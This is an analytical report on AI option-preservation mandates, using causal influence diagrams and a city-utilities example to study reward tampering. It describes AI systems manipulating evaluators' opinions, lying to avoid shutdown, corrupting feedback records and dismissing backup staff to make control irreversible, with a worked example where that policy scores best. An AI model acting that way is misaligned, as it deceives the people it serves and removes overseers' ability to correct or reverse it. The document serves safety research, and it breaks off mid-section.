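# Would an AI told to keep humanity's options open try to reduce the demand for them? An analysis with causal influence diagrams

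## Background: keeping options open, reward tampering and causal influence diagrams

An option-preservation mandate is an instruction to an artificial intelligence (AI) system to keep people able to reverse or replace the arrangements it brings about. The idea comes from philosophers and AI researchers who expect people to make very large decisions before they know which are mistakes. If people judge the system by how often they ask to undo what it has done, it can earn a good record either by preserving their ability to undo it or by making them stop wanting to. This problem belongs to a wider family that researchers call reward tampering and analyse with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs of causes and effects in which some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others represent what the agent maximises.

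Suppose a city hands its water and power utilities to an AI on condition that it can take them back. The AI runs the pumps, buys electricity, sets tariffs and schedules repairs, all more cheaply than the old utility did. To take the utilities back, the city needs engineers who can still run the plants by hand, control software it owns, and a contract it can end. These cost money and decay; after ten years without practice, the engineers are not much of a backup. The council cannot easily test whether the handover is reversible without reversing it, so it tracks reversal demand, meaning the petitions, complaints and votes that ask for the utilities to return to public hands. A year with little reversal demand may mean that the service is good and the city could still take over, but it may equally mean that the AI dismissed the engineers and spent part of the savings on a campaign about how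 badly the old utility ran things.

### Why people want an AI to keep options open

Two worries motivate such mandates: people may be wrong about what is worth wanting, and they cannot undo every mistake. The philosopher William MacAskill begins with the first worry in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He writes that members of every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society looks like, and that their descendants found the errors obvious. He sees no reason why a utopia designed today should fare better. He therefore recommends aiming for a waystation, "viatopia", from which society can still get close to the best future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager with no idea what to do in life can still know that a good education will help. MacAskill's provisional list of conditions includes "Preserving optionality, so a wide variety of futures remain possible".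 He also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the viatopian structures themselves, so he is not asking for everything to stay reversible. The arrangements that let a society correct its course should presumably be hard to undo.

In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) discuss the worry about irreversible mistakes. They argue against Nick Bostrom's Maxipok principle, that anyone who wants to improve the long-term future should focus overwhelmingly on reducing existential risk. They argue that values, institutions and distributions of power can also lock in, and that these shape how good the future is even if humanity survives. A city that can no longer get its water back is a small, local example of lock-in.

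An earlier proposal makes the deference to later judgement more mechanical. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center (ARC) report on getting AI models to reveal what they know, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how someone could guide an AI whose actions have consequences beyond that person's understanding. In their sketch, the person judges only the next 24 hours of their own life and chooses whom to trust with later judgements, by default a near-future version of themselves. That delegate chooses another, and so on, until somebody far down the chain understands enough to evaluate the distant future. The AI has to keep the person safe in the meantime.

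Leaving the verdict to future people is attractive only if the AI has not manufactured their opinions. But freezing present opinions also has a drawback. In the online discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a commenter worried that an AI might satisfy wants that people would rather not have, and so lock those wants in. The commenter noted that some people truly want to hurt others to get ahead. A mandate to preserve options therefore has to let people change their minds while ruling out some of the ways an AI might change them.

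None of these writers proposes scoring an AI by reversal demand, the number of requests to undo things. This report considers that measure because a mandate needs some measure of success, and such requests are easy to observe. Other proposals reward an AI directly for human power, or aim at corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown.

### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first version 2019) studies reinforcement-learning agents, which choose actions to collect as much of a numerical reward as they can. The paper distinguishes the reward that designers intend from the reward that the agent observes. The observed reward comes from a process in which a program turns information from sensors into a number, and users can often correct the program. An agent tampers with its reward when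 it influences this process inappropriately and so weakens or breaks the relation between the observed reward and the intended task.

One kind of tampering changes the reward function, the rule that turns information into reward. Designers assume that certain conditions will hold, such as the agent leaving the program's source code and the users' feedback alone, and hope that the implemented rule will then eventually match the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences the rule by making one of these conditions fail. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the implemented rule initially rewards rocks. If the agent steps on a tile that represents the user, the rule switches to the intended one. Two other tiles let the agent switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and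 +1. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to +1 and then pushes all the rocks and diamonds to the goal area.

The reward can also go wrong if the agent leaves the rule intact but corrupts its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent covers its field of view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area, where the rule counts them as real. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to register as having arrived, and stops driving. Christiano and colleagues describe a larger-scale version, in which an AI doctors camera feeds to show contented people when the reality is different.

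Exploiting a badly specified reward is a separate problem, in which the rule and its inputs work as built but the rule rewards something the designers never meant to reward. If the city's contract counts only petitions filed before the end of June, an AI could save its unpopular changes for July without tampering with the count or with what the residents know. The distinction is a little blurred in the source. Everitt and colleagues exclude such "gaming" from reward tampering in their introduction, but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which a corrupted input makes the rule give the wrong reward.

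The classification gets harder when the reward comes from people, because people are both the rule and the sensor. An AI that hides a contamination report from residents corrupts the information they judge from, while one that teaches them not to care who owns the pipes changes how they judge. Everitt and colleagues mention the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". If the hypothesis is true, they count this as reward tampering, assuming that the algorithms' intended task was to serve useful content. The classification depends on that assumption about intent. Similarly, a tile in the rocks-and-diamonds grid is part of a reward function only because the designers interpret it that way, and without that interpretation nobody could say that tampering had occurred. Whether a campaign aimed at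 the city's residents is tampering likewise depends on the conditions under which the council meant the residents' opinions to count.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph. It combines the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl with influence diagrams, which decision analysts have used since the 1980s. Each node is a variable. A square marks a decision, whose value the agent chooses, and a diamond marks a utility, which is a number. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its utilities. Round nodes, called chance nodes, stand for everything else. A solid arrow means that one variable may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility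 node.

*Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) uses the example of a Mr Jones who decides whether to water his lawn. The sprinkler is the square, the greenness of the grass is the diamond, and the weather and the forecast are circles. Solid arrows run from the weather to the forecast and the grass, and from the sprinkler to the grass. A dotted arrow runs from the forecast to the sprinkler, because Mr Jones reads the forecast before he decides. Another dotted arrow can run to the sprinkler from the arrival of the newspaper, which he also notices but which has no bearing on the lawn.

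To calculate anything, the modeller has to add details that the arrows don't give, such as how likely rain is, how often the forecast is right, and how green the grass gets in each case. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structural causal influence model" for a diagram with these details included. In such a model, every variable except the decision is a fixed function of the variables with arrows into it and of a random background term. The modeller can therefore work out what the grass would have looked like on the same day, with the same values of the background terms, if Mr Jones had left the sprinkler off. The agent supplies the function for the decision, called its policy, which maps what it observes to what it does. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

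*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reports that safety researchers have used these models to study reward tampering, classifiers that rely on proxies for protected categories, and recommenders that polarise their users' politics, and to try to define honesty, deception and manipulation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

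### The control incentive and its path criterion

Mr Jones would benefit from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler doesn't affect it. Under an older definition of incentives, he would still have an incentive to control it. Carey and colleagues point out that this definition also implies that a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could do so. They wanted a definition that covers only what an agent can influence with the decision available to it.

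In words, an agent has a control incentive on a variable X if its expected utility would change were X to take the value that another available action would give it, with everything else still following from the agent's own choice. Carey and colleagues require this for every optimal policy π\*. For each such policy there must be some situation s (a set of values for the variables the agent observes, with a probability above zero) and some other available action d for which

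$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,W \mid s,\ \pi^*\,\big] \neq \mathbb{E}\big[\,W(X_d) \mid s,\ \pi^*\,\big]$$

Here W is the agent's total utility, so the left-hand side is the total utility the agent expects in situation s if it follows its policy. On the right, X\_d is the value X would have had under action d, and W(X\_d) is the total utility when X has that value and the rest of the world responds to the action the agent actually took. Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone changes the agent's utility, there is a control incentive on X. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an "instrumental control incentive".

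The formula uses "≠" rather than "greater than", so an agent has a control incentive on X whether changing X would raise or lower its utility. The incentive can therefore be a reason to leave X as it is.

The arrows in a diagram are often enough to rule out a control incentive, without any numbers. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with a single decision D admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, which follows the arrows forwards, leads from D through X to a utility node U. "Admits" means that at least one model with those arrows has the incentive. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so there is no incentive. Where there is a path, Carey and colleagues construct a model in which every node on it copies the one before, so that utility equals the decision and depends on it through X. For Mr Jones, the grass meets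 the condition, but the weather and the forecast do not, because no arrow leads to them from the sprinkler.

Carey and colleagues apply the criterion to a social media system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Posts influence users' opinions, which influence clicks, so a path from posts to clicks runs through opinions, and the system may have a control incentive on them. Designers can do little to stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of users' original opinions. Changing users' opinions then does not affect the reward, provided that the prediction does not include the effect of changing them.

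More recently, *MONA* (2025) used causal influence diagrams to analyze a training method that rewards an agent for the immediate results of each step and for an overseer's approval of it. Such an agent's action affects its utility only through the state and rewards of the current step. An ordinary reinforcement learner's action also affects its utility through every later state and reward, so a plan that pays off only after several steps of manipulation can be worth starting.

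Deleting a path may not prevent the behaviour it was meant to stop. Carey and colleagues warn that if another variable is a proxy for X, a control incentive on the proxy can induce the same decisions as one on X would. Other learners in the system can also bring the behaviour back. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of actor-critic training, in which an actor chooses actions to get good marks from a critic, and the critic learns to give marks that predict the real reward. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world and get more reward, although it does not meet the single-decision definition of a control incentive.

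### What a path proves

Three claims about an incentive are easy to confuse. A diagram admits a control incentive on X if some model with those arrows has one. A model with specific numbers has the incentive if the inequality above holds in it. The best policy acts on the incentive if an agent following that policy steers X. A path shows only that the diagram admits the incentive, because a function may ignore its inputs. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams to show that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present.

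Three nodes are enough to see the difference. Let the city's AI choose between running a campaign to soothe the residents (D = 1) and not running it (D = 0). Let X be 1 if the residents are content with the handover and 0 if they are not, and let U be the AI's score. Arrows run from D to X and from X to U, and a direct arrow from D to U allows the campaign to have a cost. The AI observes nothing beforehand, so there is only one situation to consider. With invented numbers, the same diagram covers all of these models:

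| Residents' contentment | AI's score | Best action | Control incentive on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = D | U = 10X | campaign | yes |
| X = 0, whatever the AI does | U = 10X | either | no |
| X = D | U = 5, whatever X is | either | no |
| X = D | U = 10X − 3D | campaign | yes |
| X = D | U = 10X − 12D | no campaign | yes |

If the campaign doesn't affect the residents, or their contentment doesn't affect the score, the incentive disappears even though the path remains in the diagram. In the bottom row, the AI scores 0 without the campaign and 10 − 12 = −2 with it, so the best policy is to leave the residents alone. But if the residents' contentment, X, took the value the campaign would give it without the AI campaigning, the score would be 10. Since 10 differs from 0, the model has a control incentive on the residents' contentment, although the best policy does not act on it. To predict that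 an AI told to preserve options would try to change public opinion, we therefore need to know how much doing so would add to its score and subtract from it, as well as whether the diagram contains such a path.

Even complete figures may not determine what the agent does. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe a recommender that scores 1 if its user watches and 0 otherwise. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the recommender knows which. The user watches anything that matches this preference and anything addictive. Matching the preference and serving addictive content both earn the maximum score, so there is a control incentive on watching under either policy, and nothing in the model favours the helpful policy.

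Ward and colleagues want to identify an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, which they distinguish from a control incentive. They test whether an outcome was a reason by guaranteeing it in advance and seeing whether the agent changes course. In the model where campaigning takes 3 off the AI's score, if contentment were guaranteed, the AI would score 10 by doing nothing and 7 by campaigning. It would drop the campaign, so contentment was its reason for campaigning. Ward and colleagues also apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far end of the level. When the experimenters placed the coin directly in front of one agent, it carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not, on its own, the reason for its policy, even though the coin was the goal of the game. Agents trained with coins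 in many different places went to the coin.

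## The model: an AI scored by requests for reversal

An AI that runs a city's water and power can lower demand for reversal by improving the service, changing the residents or losing their petitions. A causal influence diagram can show these routes separately. The parts of the diagram below come from published work on reward tampering, but the combination is new and the numbers are invented.

### Nodes and arrows

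The diagram has one square, A, for the AI's decision about how to run the utilities, what to do with the backup and what to tell the residents. Q is the quality of the arrangement, meaning whether the water is clean, the power stays on and the bills are bearable. O is the availability of reversal, which depends on the engineers, the software and the contract. D is the demand for reversal, and the diamond R is the AI's score.

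The remaining circle, Θ, is the evaluator state, meaning the preferences, beliefs and moods that determine how people judge the arrangement and whether they ask to undo it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea as a person's changeable "cognitive state", with a separate reward function for each state. The state includes both preferences and beliefs because the methods that learn rewards from human feedback don't separate them. Such a method might infer that someone wants breakfast at eight and dislikes it at nine, when the only change is that the person has eaten. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a change of belief as a change of reward function. But they point out that anyone who models beliefs separately still has to decide how to use them, for instance by scoring outcomes as people would if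 their beliefs were correct. They also expect their framework could treat a whole society as the evaluator, as the city example does.

| Arrow | Reason for it in the city |
|---|---|
| A → Q | The AI runs the pumps, sets the tariffs and schedules the repairs. |
| A → O | It can keep the engineers in practice or dismiss them. |
| A → Θ | It writes the bills, the public notices and the replies to complaints. |
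| Q → D | Residents with brown water ask for the old utility back. |
| Θ → D | Residents with the same water differ in whether they ask. |
| D → R | The council scores the AI on the requests it receives. |
| O → R | The backup affects whether the city can meet a request, and it costs money. |
| A → R | Publicity campaigns cost money too. |

The missing arrows are also assumptions. The diagram has no arrow from O to D, so making reversal impossible changes what happens to a request but not how likely people are to make one. In practice, residents who hear that the engineers have gone might decide that petitioning is pointless, or rush to petition while they still can. There is also no arrow from Q to Θ, because Θ describes how residents would respond to any given level of service. Someone who stops complaining because the water has cleared therefore has the same Θ as before.

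A path runs from A through Θ and D to R, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the evaluator state. The path from posts through opinions to clicks in the social media example has the same shape. There is also a path through Q, but *Agent Incentives* warns that a diagram doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger. Whether the AI would gain more by mending pipes or by soothing residents depends on how the council turns requests into a score.

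### Three ways to score requests

Let d be the probability that the residents demand reversal, and r the probability that a demand is refused. A demand counts as refused whenever it goes unmet, whether because the council turns it down or because nobody is left who can operate the plant.

The simplest rule gives the AI a score of −d, which rewards it for few demands. This score doesn't depend on whether the city can still go back, so the AI has no control incentive on O. A contented city gets the maximum score even if it can't go back. Dismissing the engineers doesn't change the AI's score, but if the council also rewards savings, the AI has a reason to dismiss them.

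Alternatively, the council could penalise only refused demands, with a score of −d × r. The AI can then raise its score by honouring demands or by preventing them. Cutting the chance of a demand by one percentage point raises the score by r points, while cutting the chance of refusal by one percentage point raises it by d points. Preventing demands therefore raises the score little when they are nearly always honoured. Keeping the engineers also raises it little when the residents hardly ever make demands, so an AI that has already soothed the residents has less reason to keep them.

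The council might instead want evidence that reversal works, and reward the AI for many honoured demands, with a score of d × (1 − r). This gives the AI a reason to keep the engineers in practice, but also a reason to provoke requests. For example, it could let the water turn brown every spring, wait for petitions, and then hand over the pumps without resistance.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) found both temptations in a model of an AI with a shutdown button. Their agent acts, sees whether the programmers press the button, and acts again. It gets its ordinary utility if they don't press it, and a fixed utility c for shutting down if they do. They prove that the agent will give up some ordinary utility to make a press less likely if c is too low, and more likely if c is too high.

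Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that normal conduct earns 10 if nobody presses the button, and that the chance of a press is 0.4. For a cost of 1 in ordinary utility, the agent could reassure the programmers with lies, which cuts the chance to 0.05, or alarm them, which raises it to 0.9. Its expected utilities are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{normal conduct:}\quad & 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4c = 6 + 0.4c\\
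\text{lies:}\quad & 0.95 \times 9 + 0.05c = 8.55 + 0.05c\\
\text{alarm:}\quad & 0.1 \times 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c
\end{aligned}$$

Lying beats normal conduct when c is below about 7.3, and causing alarm beats it when c is above 10.2. Soares and colleagues suggest setting c equal to the utility available without a press, which is 10 here, so that the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. They particularly worry about payoffs that are too high, because an agent that cannot press its own button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it.

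The rule that penalises only refused requests partly achieves this balance. An honoured request scores zero, and so does the absence of a request. If every request were honoured, the AI would have no reason to care whether people made one. The balance fails to the extent that requests are refused. It also fails if the AI gets other rewards by staying in charge, such as credit for each year's savings, because an honoured request would end those rewards.

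The problem can also arise with other payoffs. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that an agent can meet several seemingly harmless conditions and still often try to prevent or cause a press of its shutdown button, even when it must give something up to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out one of the theorems. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. It reliably prevents a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably causes a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this assumption.

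One way to make an agent care is to penalise interference. Soares and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because the agent would still have an incentive to search for ways of influencing the programmers that the penalty doesn't count as deception.

*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes building agents whose goal is to be shut down, and argues that the risk of their manipulating people into shutting them down is not so serious. One attraction of the proposal is that an agent with access to its own off-button would simply press it. An AI rewarded for honoured demands has no such shortcut, because somebody else has to make the demand.

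An AI can prompt a request for reversal without doing anything wrong. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires agents that never try to cause the shutdown button to be pressed. Thorstad drops that requirement to avoid assuming that an agent does wrong by encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. If the city's AI finds that it has been adding too much chlorine and tells everyone, demand for reversal will rise, as it should. So a rise in demand needs as much interpretation as a fall.

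### When a fall in demand is tampering

Suppose that petitions for reversal drop from 4,000 a year to 1,500. We can use the diagram to divide this drop by cause if we ask how many petitions the residents would have filed had they received the new service but kept their old evaluator state. If the answer is 3,000, better service accounts for 1,000 of the drop and changes in the residents account for the other 1,500. The council cannot observe this answer directly, but it might estimate it roughly by asking people in a similar town, where nobody has received the AI's messages, to judge the service.

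Better service eliminated 1,000 petitions through the intended path, A → Q → D. The other 1,500 disappeared through Θ, which makes that part of the reduction suspect, but people also change their minds when they learn something true. For example, if the AI publishes audited accounts showing that the old utility lost a third of its water to leaks, some residents will have a good reason to drop their petitions.

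Shaping is any action by the AI that changes the evaluator state without improving the arrangement or the way back. Publishing the accounts and running a campaign of lies are both shaping. Evaluator tampering is shaping that breaks the conditions under which the designers meant people's judgements to count. This definition takes the intended conditions that Everitt and colleagues use for reward functions and applies them to people. Formally, the conditions are a list of permitted combinations of situation and action. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent must not step on the tiles that change the rewards or walk around the user who would correct them, since both count as tampering.

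The council could write its own list, which might require the AI to make no false or misleading statements about the service or the alternatives, publish all water tests within a week, leave residents' other sources of information alone, hold the annual public hearing, and log every request as filed. This list would allow the AI to publish the audited accounts but not a doctored version. It would also rule out cancelling the hearing, even though that involves no lie. Heavy advertising that is accurate but one-sided would be harder to classify, and the council would have to decide whether to allow it.

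Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the council could leave that decision to a better diagram. In one of their examples, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 beforehand, but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. In another, an AI can nudge a tired woman called Diana to get off the sofa and exercise. She rates the nudge at −100 while tired, but at +100 once she has energy. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, but no rule based only on mathematical structure can recommend both, because the two problems have the same states, actions, rewards and dynamics.

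One possible objection is that the models leave out too much, and that a full description would include whatever makes conspiracy theories different from exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete specification, but answer that it would be very hard to include everything relevant and to elicit it from people as rewards. In the city's case, a fuller model would still depend on the council's conditions, because the modeller would need them to know that false statements matter and better tariffs don't.

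The council also cannot identify manipulation by looking for money spent on lowering demand. Soares and colleagues use such actions in their proofs but warn that some are innocent. For example, an agent might take extra care to ensure that a system it has built also accepts correction, and so persuade the programmers that they don't need to press the button. The city's AI could spend money on drills in which the engineers run the plant by hand, and some worried residents would stop petitioning. These drills don't even count as shaping, because they make it easier for the city to return to manual control.

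Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, explain why designers should be reluctant to specify the opinions that residents should end up with. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, and give political beliefs as a possible example. There may be no ethical ranking of such beliefs, or it may be unethical to write one into a machine. Designers may also want a division of labour, as when judges apply the law and ignore the political consequences. The council's conditions avoid the difficulty because they restrict what the AI does and leave open how many residents ought to want their water company back.

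Farquhar and colleagues also distinguish influencing people as a means from influencing them as a side effect. An AI that runs the utilities for a decade will change opinions whether or not it gains anything from the change. They want to remove the agent's incentive to control the delicate part, but this approach is safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm. Influencing people as a means is not quite the same as tampering. An AI might publish honest accounts purely because they reduce demand, which would use the residents' beliefs as a means without breaking a condition. It might also break a condition by accident, for example by letting the complaints line fail during a software update.

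### Preferences, beliefs and records

An AI scored by requests for reversal can reduce the number on its record by changing what people want, what they believe or what the record contains. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, changing preferences resembles tampering with the reward function, changing beliefs resembles tampering with its inputs, and changing the record corrupts the feedback data.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an attack on preferences. A personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to maximise the answers. It may make the user easier to satisfy, for instance by giving them a habit of awarding high ratings or tastes that follow simple rules. Similarly, the city's AI could try to persuade residents that low bills are all that matters in a utility and that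 public control is a fad for people with too much free time. Residents could then stop caring about the handover even if they knew every fact about it.

An attack on residents' beliefs leaves their values unchanged. Residents who would gladly pay a little more for public control might drop the idea if the AI falsely told them that it would double their bills. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, mention a less direct method, in which an AI persuades users not to trust the sources most likely to criticise it. They also point out that bad information damages some kinds of feedback more than others. A misinformed supervisor may approve of something they would otherwise reject, but the mistake doesn't affect their bank balance. Likewise, false claims about bills would distort the city's petitions but not a laboratory's readings of the city's water.

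An AI can change the information people receive without tampering with it. Everitt and colleagues allow the relation between the world and the reward function's inputs to vary within an intended range, and count a change as tampering only if it takes the relation outside that range. If an agent and its reward function share a camera, for example, the agent can turn its head and change the picture without tampering. Opening a water bill with the month's good news is perhaps also within the range, but deleting the contamination results from the website is outside it. As with the other conditions, the designers have to specify where the range ends.

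To show an attack on the record, the diagram needs another node between D and R for the requests the council sees, with an arrow from A into it. This follows the models of Kumar and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues, which distinguish the feedback a user gives from the possibly corrupted feedback the agent receives. One of their examples is an AI economist that influences survey techniques so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment stays the same. The city's AI could reclassify petitions as "general enquiries", or redesign the billing app and leave the request form four menus deep. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar borderline case, in which an assistant magnifies a user's screen and makes parts of its own feedback survey harder to notice. Changes like these have ordinary purposes, so a designer may corrupt the record without meaning to.

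The attacks can have the same effect on the score. Kumar and colleagues observe that tampering with the function that computes feedback is no different from corrupting its output at every step, if the agent observes the same feedback in both cases. A resident who no longer wants to petition and a resident whose petition vanishes both add nothing to the count. But the two cases differ greatly for the residents, and in how easily anyone can put things right.

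Kumar and colleagues built something like this second difference into REALab, a simulated world in which feedback takes a physical form. The reward is the distance between two blocks, either of which the agent can push. When the simulation writes a new reward, it places one block relative to the original position of the other, the base. If the agent has moved only the non-base block, the next reward is correct again, but if it has moved the base, every later reward is wrong. In the city, an auditor who finds the misfiled petitions can restore the count, and one who finds a false claim can publish a correction, though some residents may not believe it. People may see nothing to correct if the AI has changed what they want.

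### The running example

The later calculations use one small case. The AI chooses whether to keep the way back or close it, and whether to leave the residents alone or shape them. Closing the way back means dismissing the standby engineers and letting the city's own software lapse. Shaping means running a campaign that exaggerates the old utility's failures. The council's conditions forbid misleading people about the alternative, so in this example shaping is also evaluator tampering. Service quality is the same whatever the AI does, and requests are recorded accurately, so neither better service nor lost petitions can explain a fall in demand.

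The score follows the rule that penalises refused demands, with two additions:

$$\text{score} = 0.10\,c \;-\; P(\text{demand}) \times P(\text{refusal}) \;-\; k\,s$$

Here c is 1 if the AI closes the way back and 0 if it keeps it open, and s is 1 if the AI shapes the residents and 0 if it leaves them alone. The cost of the campaign, k, may be zero. The 0.10 represents the money saved by not maintaining a backup. One unit of score is the penalty for a demand that is certain to be made and refused, so the saving offsets a one-in-ten chance of a refused demand.

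| Action | Saving | P(refusal) | P(demand) among residents afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the way back, leave people alone | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Keep the way back, shape people | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Close the way back, leave people alone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Close the way back, shape people | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Even when the way back is open, one demand for reversal in ten fails because backups are imperfect. When it is closed, one in ten still succeeds, perhaps because the city hires engineers from elsewhere. The chance of a demand depends only on whether the AI has shaped the residents, since the diagram has no arrow from O to D.

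Which of the four actions scores best depends on whose demand the formula counts, which the formula does not specify. A future-reward objective uses the residents as they are after the AI acts, so the campaign cuts P(demand) to 0.05. A current-reward objective uses the residents as they are when the AI chooses. A counterfactual-evaluator objective uses the residents who would have existed had the AI followed a fixed default policy.

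## Scoring by future evaluators: when the incentive to tamper appears

A future-reward objective has the same form as the one that Everitt and colleagues attribute to a standard reinforcement learner, which maximises

$$\sum_{t} R(S_t;\,\Theta_t)$$

Here S\_t is the state of the world at time t, and Θ\_t is the reward function in force then, which the agent's earlier actions may have changed. In the city, the AI could use the path A → Θ → D → R. Its campaign changes the residents, who then petition less, so the council counts fewer refused petitions against it. Whether this increases the AI's reward depends on the numbers.

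### Solving the running example

Suppose first that the campaign costs nothing, so k = 0.

| Action | Saving − P(demand) × P(refusal) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the way back, leave people alone | 0 − 0.40 × 0.10 | −0.040 |
| Keep the way back, shape people | 0 − 0.05 × 0.10 | −0.005 |
| Close the way back, leave people alone | 0.10 − 0.40 × 0.90 | −0.260 |
| Close the way back, shape people | 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.90 | +0.055 |

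The AI does best by dismissing the engineers and misleading the residents, which is the outcome the mandate was meant to prevent.

Without the campaign, closing the way back would lower the AI's expected score by 0.220. After the campaign, closing it raises the score by 0.060. Closing saves 0.10 but raises the chance of refusal by 0.80, so it benefits the AI only if the chance of a demand is below 0.10 / 0.80, or one in eight. Without the campaign, the chance that residents will petition is 0.40, which is high enough to keep the engineers in their jobs. The campaign removes that protection by lowering the chance below one in eight.

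Closing the way back also makes the campaign more valuable. The campaign lowers the chance of a demand by 0.35, so the gain is 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.035 if the way back is kept and 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315, nine times as much, if it is closed. So if a city has already lost its engineers, perhaps through a budget cut unrelated to the AI, the AI has a much stronger reason to influence public opinion.

### What the campaign would have to cost

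If the campaign lowers the AI's score by k, the AI gets 0.055 − k by campaigning and closing the way back, and −0.040 by doing neither. It therefore does both if k is below 0.095 and neither if k is above that. It never campaigns while keeping the engineers, because dismissing them adds another 0.060 once it has campaigned. If the council employed the engineers, so that the AI could not dismiss them, the AI would campaign only if k were below 0.035, so protecting the way back also gives the residents some protection.

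At a cost of 0.20, the best policy is the one the council wants, but the AI still has a control incentive on the evaluator state. If we hold the AI's action fixed and set the residents' opinions to the value the campaign would give them, the chance of a demand falls to 0.05 and the score rises from −0.040 to −0.005. The AI would therefore benefit if a newspaper ran the same misleading story at the newspaper's expense.

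The council is then relying on k staying above 0.095. An easier way to reach residents could bring k below that threshold without any change to the AI's objective. The council could add a penalty, but the AI would discount it by the chance of being caught. A penalty of 0.5 with a one-in-ten chance of detection has the same effect as raising k by only 0.05.

### When the incentive disappears

To remove the control incentive altogether, the council has to make the AI's best score independent of what the residents think. Suppose the council improves the backup until the city honours every request as long as the way back is open. Keeping the way back open then scores 0 whether or not anyone petitions. But if campaigning carries no penalty, the AI can still score 0.055 by closing the way back and campaigning, so it does that.

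The council must also ensure that closing the way back brings the AI no net gain. If campaigning to change people's opinions doesn't itself lower the AI's score, then closing the way back and campaigning gives the AI a score equal to the saving minus 0.045. When the saving is no more than 0.045, the AI can do no better than keep the way back, and a change in opinion would leave its score at 0, so it has no control incentive. It is then indifferent about campaigning, and any reduction in its score from the campaign would give it a reason not to run one. If the campaign lowers the score by k, the saving can be as high as 0.045 + k without creating a control incentive. The saving must still not exceed 0.36, because above that, closing would raise the score even without a campaign.

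Everitt and colleagues claim that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. They mention a similar exception, which applies when the function already gives the maximum reward in every state. A weaker condition is enough in the city example, where the score has to be independent of opinion only while the way back is open.

The margin of 0.045 comes from residents whom the campaign fails to persuade. They still make a demand one time in twenty, and the city refuses nine in ten of those demands. A more persuasive AI would leave a smaller margin. If it could persuade everyone, it would remove the option to go back for any saving greater than the cost of the campaign.

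### Evaluators who change over time

The example so far has a single round, but an AI that runs utilities for a decade can campaign now and benefit later. Carroll and colleagues provide a model for this that extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Their "dynamic reward" version has a separate reward function for each cognitive state a person can be in, and the AI's actions can change that cognitive state as well as the world. The same person can then reward the same event differently at different times, and the designer has to choose which of those rewards count.

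Two of the objectives they compare are future-reward objectives:

$$U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\qquad\quad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

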